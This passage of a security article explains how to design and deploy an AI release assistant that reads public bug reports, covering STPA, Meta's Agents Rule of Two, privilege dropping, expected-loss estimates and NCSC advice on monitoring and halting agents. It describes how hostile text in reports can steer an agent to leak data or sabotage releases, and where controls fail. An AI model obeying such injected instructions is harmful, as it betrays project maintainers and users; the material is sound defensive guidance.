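For attacks on the architecture, the six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding harmful interactions between people, software and controls as well as faults in single parts. Some of their other suggestions need care. For example, the second agent they propose for checking new tasks against policy could share the first agent's weaknesses.

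Following the guidance can show that a team considered the right questions, but the team still needs its own tests to show that its controls work.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
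- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, such as human approval, or another reliable check. The rule builds on the three conditions that Willison described for data theft, but it also covers sabotage, because property C includes making changes as well as communicating.

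The release assistant has all three because it reads public bug reports, works on a repository that many developers depend on, and can change code. The team has several options.

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only reports that a maintainer has checked or rewritten | More work for maintainers, who may copy hostile text by mistake |
| B | It works on a separate public copy of the code, with no credentials | Someone else has to move each patch into the real repository |
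| C | It explains the bug and suggests a fix but changes nothing | The maintainer has to write and test the patch |

Removing B suits an open-source project because the code is already public. It also fits an idea David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If a stranger may propose a patch but not merge one, an assistant that reads the stranger's report should also be able to propose a patch but not merge it.

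Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This should keep the files from leaking, but hostile text the agent has already read could still corrupt its work on them.

The rule does little against the other two classes of attack. A malicious package in the assistant's own process can steal credentials without the agent reading any untrustworthy text. Insiders can also get past the rule. Meta's example of an agent with only B and C is an internal coding assistant that filters its data by author, and an insider may well be an approved author.

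Meta says the rule supplements principles such as least privilege, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### When to remove a capability, or not deploy at all

Suppose a maintainer suggests letting the assistant publish urgent fixes at night without approval. Users would get security patches sooner, but the central claim of the assurance case would no longer be true, because someone who could only write a bug report might then cause a release. The team has no other control that reliably distinguishes good patches from harmful ones, so it should refuse. It could arrange for a maintainer to be on call instead.

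Other capabilities are useful but not essential. Suppose the assistant's long-term memory saves maintainers 10 hours a year, worth $1,000, but attacks that use it account for a quarter of the injection losses that remain after containment, or $4,000. The team should remove the memory because those losses exceed the benefit. They would still exceed it, at $2,000, if injection losses were half the central estimate. Removing the memory also spares the team the work of monitoring it.

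To decide whether to deploy the assistant at all, the team should compare the expected losses with it to those from people doing the same work without it. Developers would still install third-party packages, and administrators could still misuse their access. Suppose that, with the same containment, expected losses without the assistant would be $24,000 a year from dependencies and $45,000 from insiders, or $69,000 in total. With the assistant, the total is $98,000. The assistant therefore adds $29,000 a year in expected losses, which the team should weigh against the value of the time it saves.

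Benefits that outweigh the risks are not enough to justify a layered defence if the worst case is intolerable. For example, a team that publishes medical device software cannot recover from a bad update if updates install automatically and nobody can reverse them. The team could let an agent draft patches on an isolated machine, but it should keep the agent out of the release process entirely.

The team also shouldn't deploy an agent that it can't control. The technology news site DIGIT quotes the NCSC as saying that an agent isn't ready if its operators can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Watching the logs may not be enough, because Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC warns agents can act faster than people can review their actions. The release team could set an automatic limit on the number of changes per hour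 and measure how long it takes to halt the assistant completely.

Another reason to wait is that nobody with enough authority will sign off on the risk of a malicious administrator. Without that sign-off, the project hasn't accepted the risk, even if the assistant is already running. A simpler tool may also do the job. The six agencies suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. A fixed script can run the tests and prepare a list of changes, and instructions hidden in a bug report can't make it do anything else.

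If the team is still unsure, it can deploy in stages. The assistant might start by suggesting fixes in writing, then edit a separate copy of the code, and request releases only after it has passed all three tests. The team should decide in advance which results would justify each step and which would reverse it. Otherwise, the assistant may keep its wider permissions after a failed test because people have become used to them.
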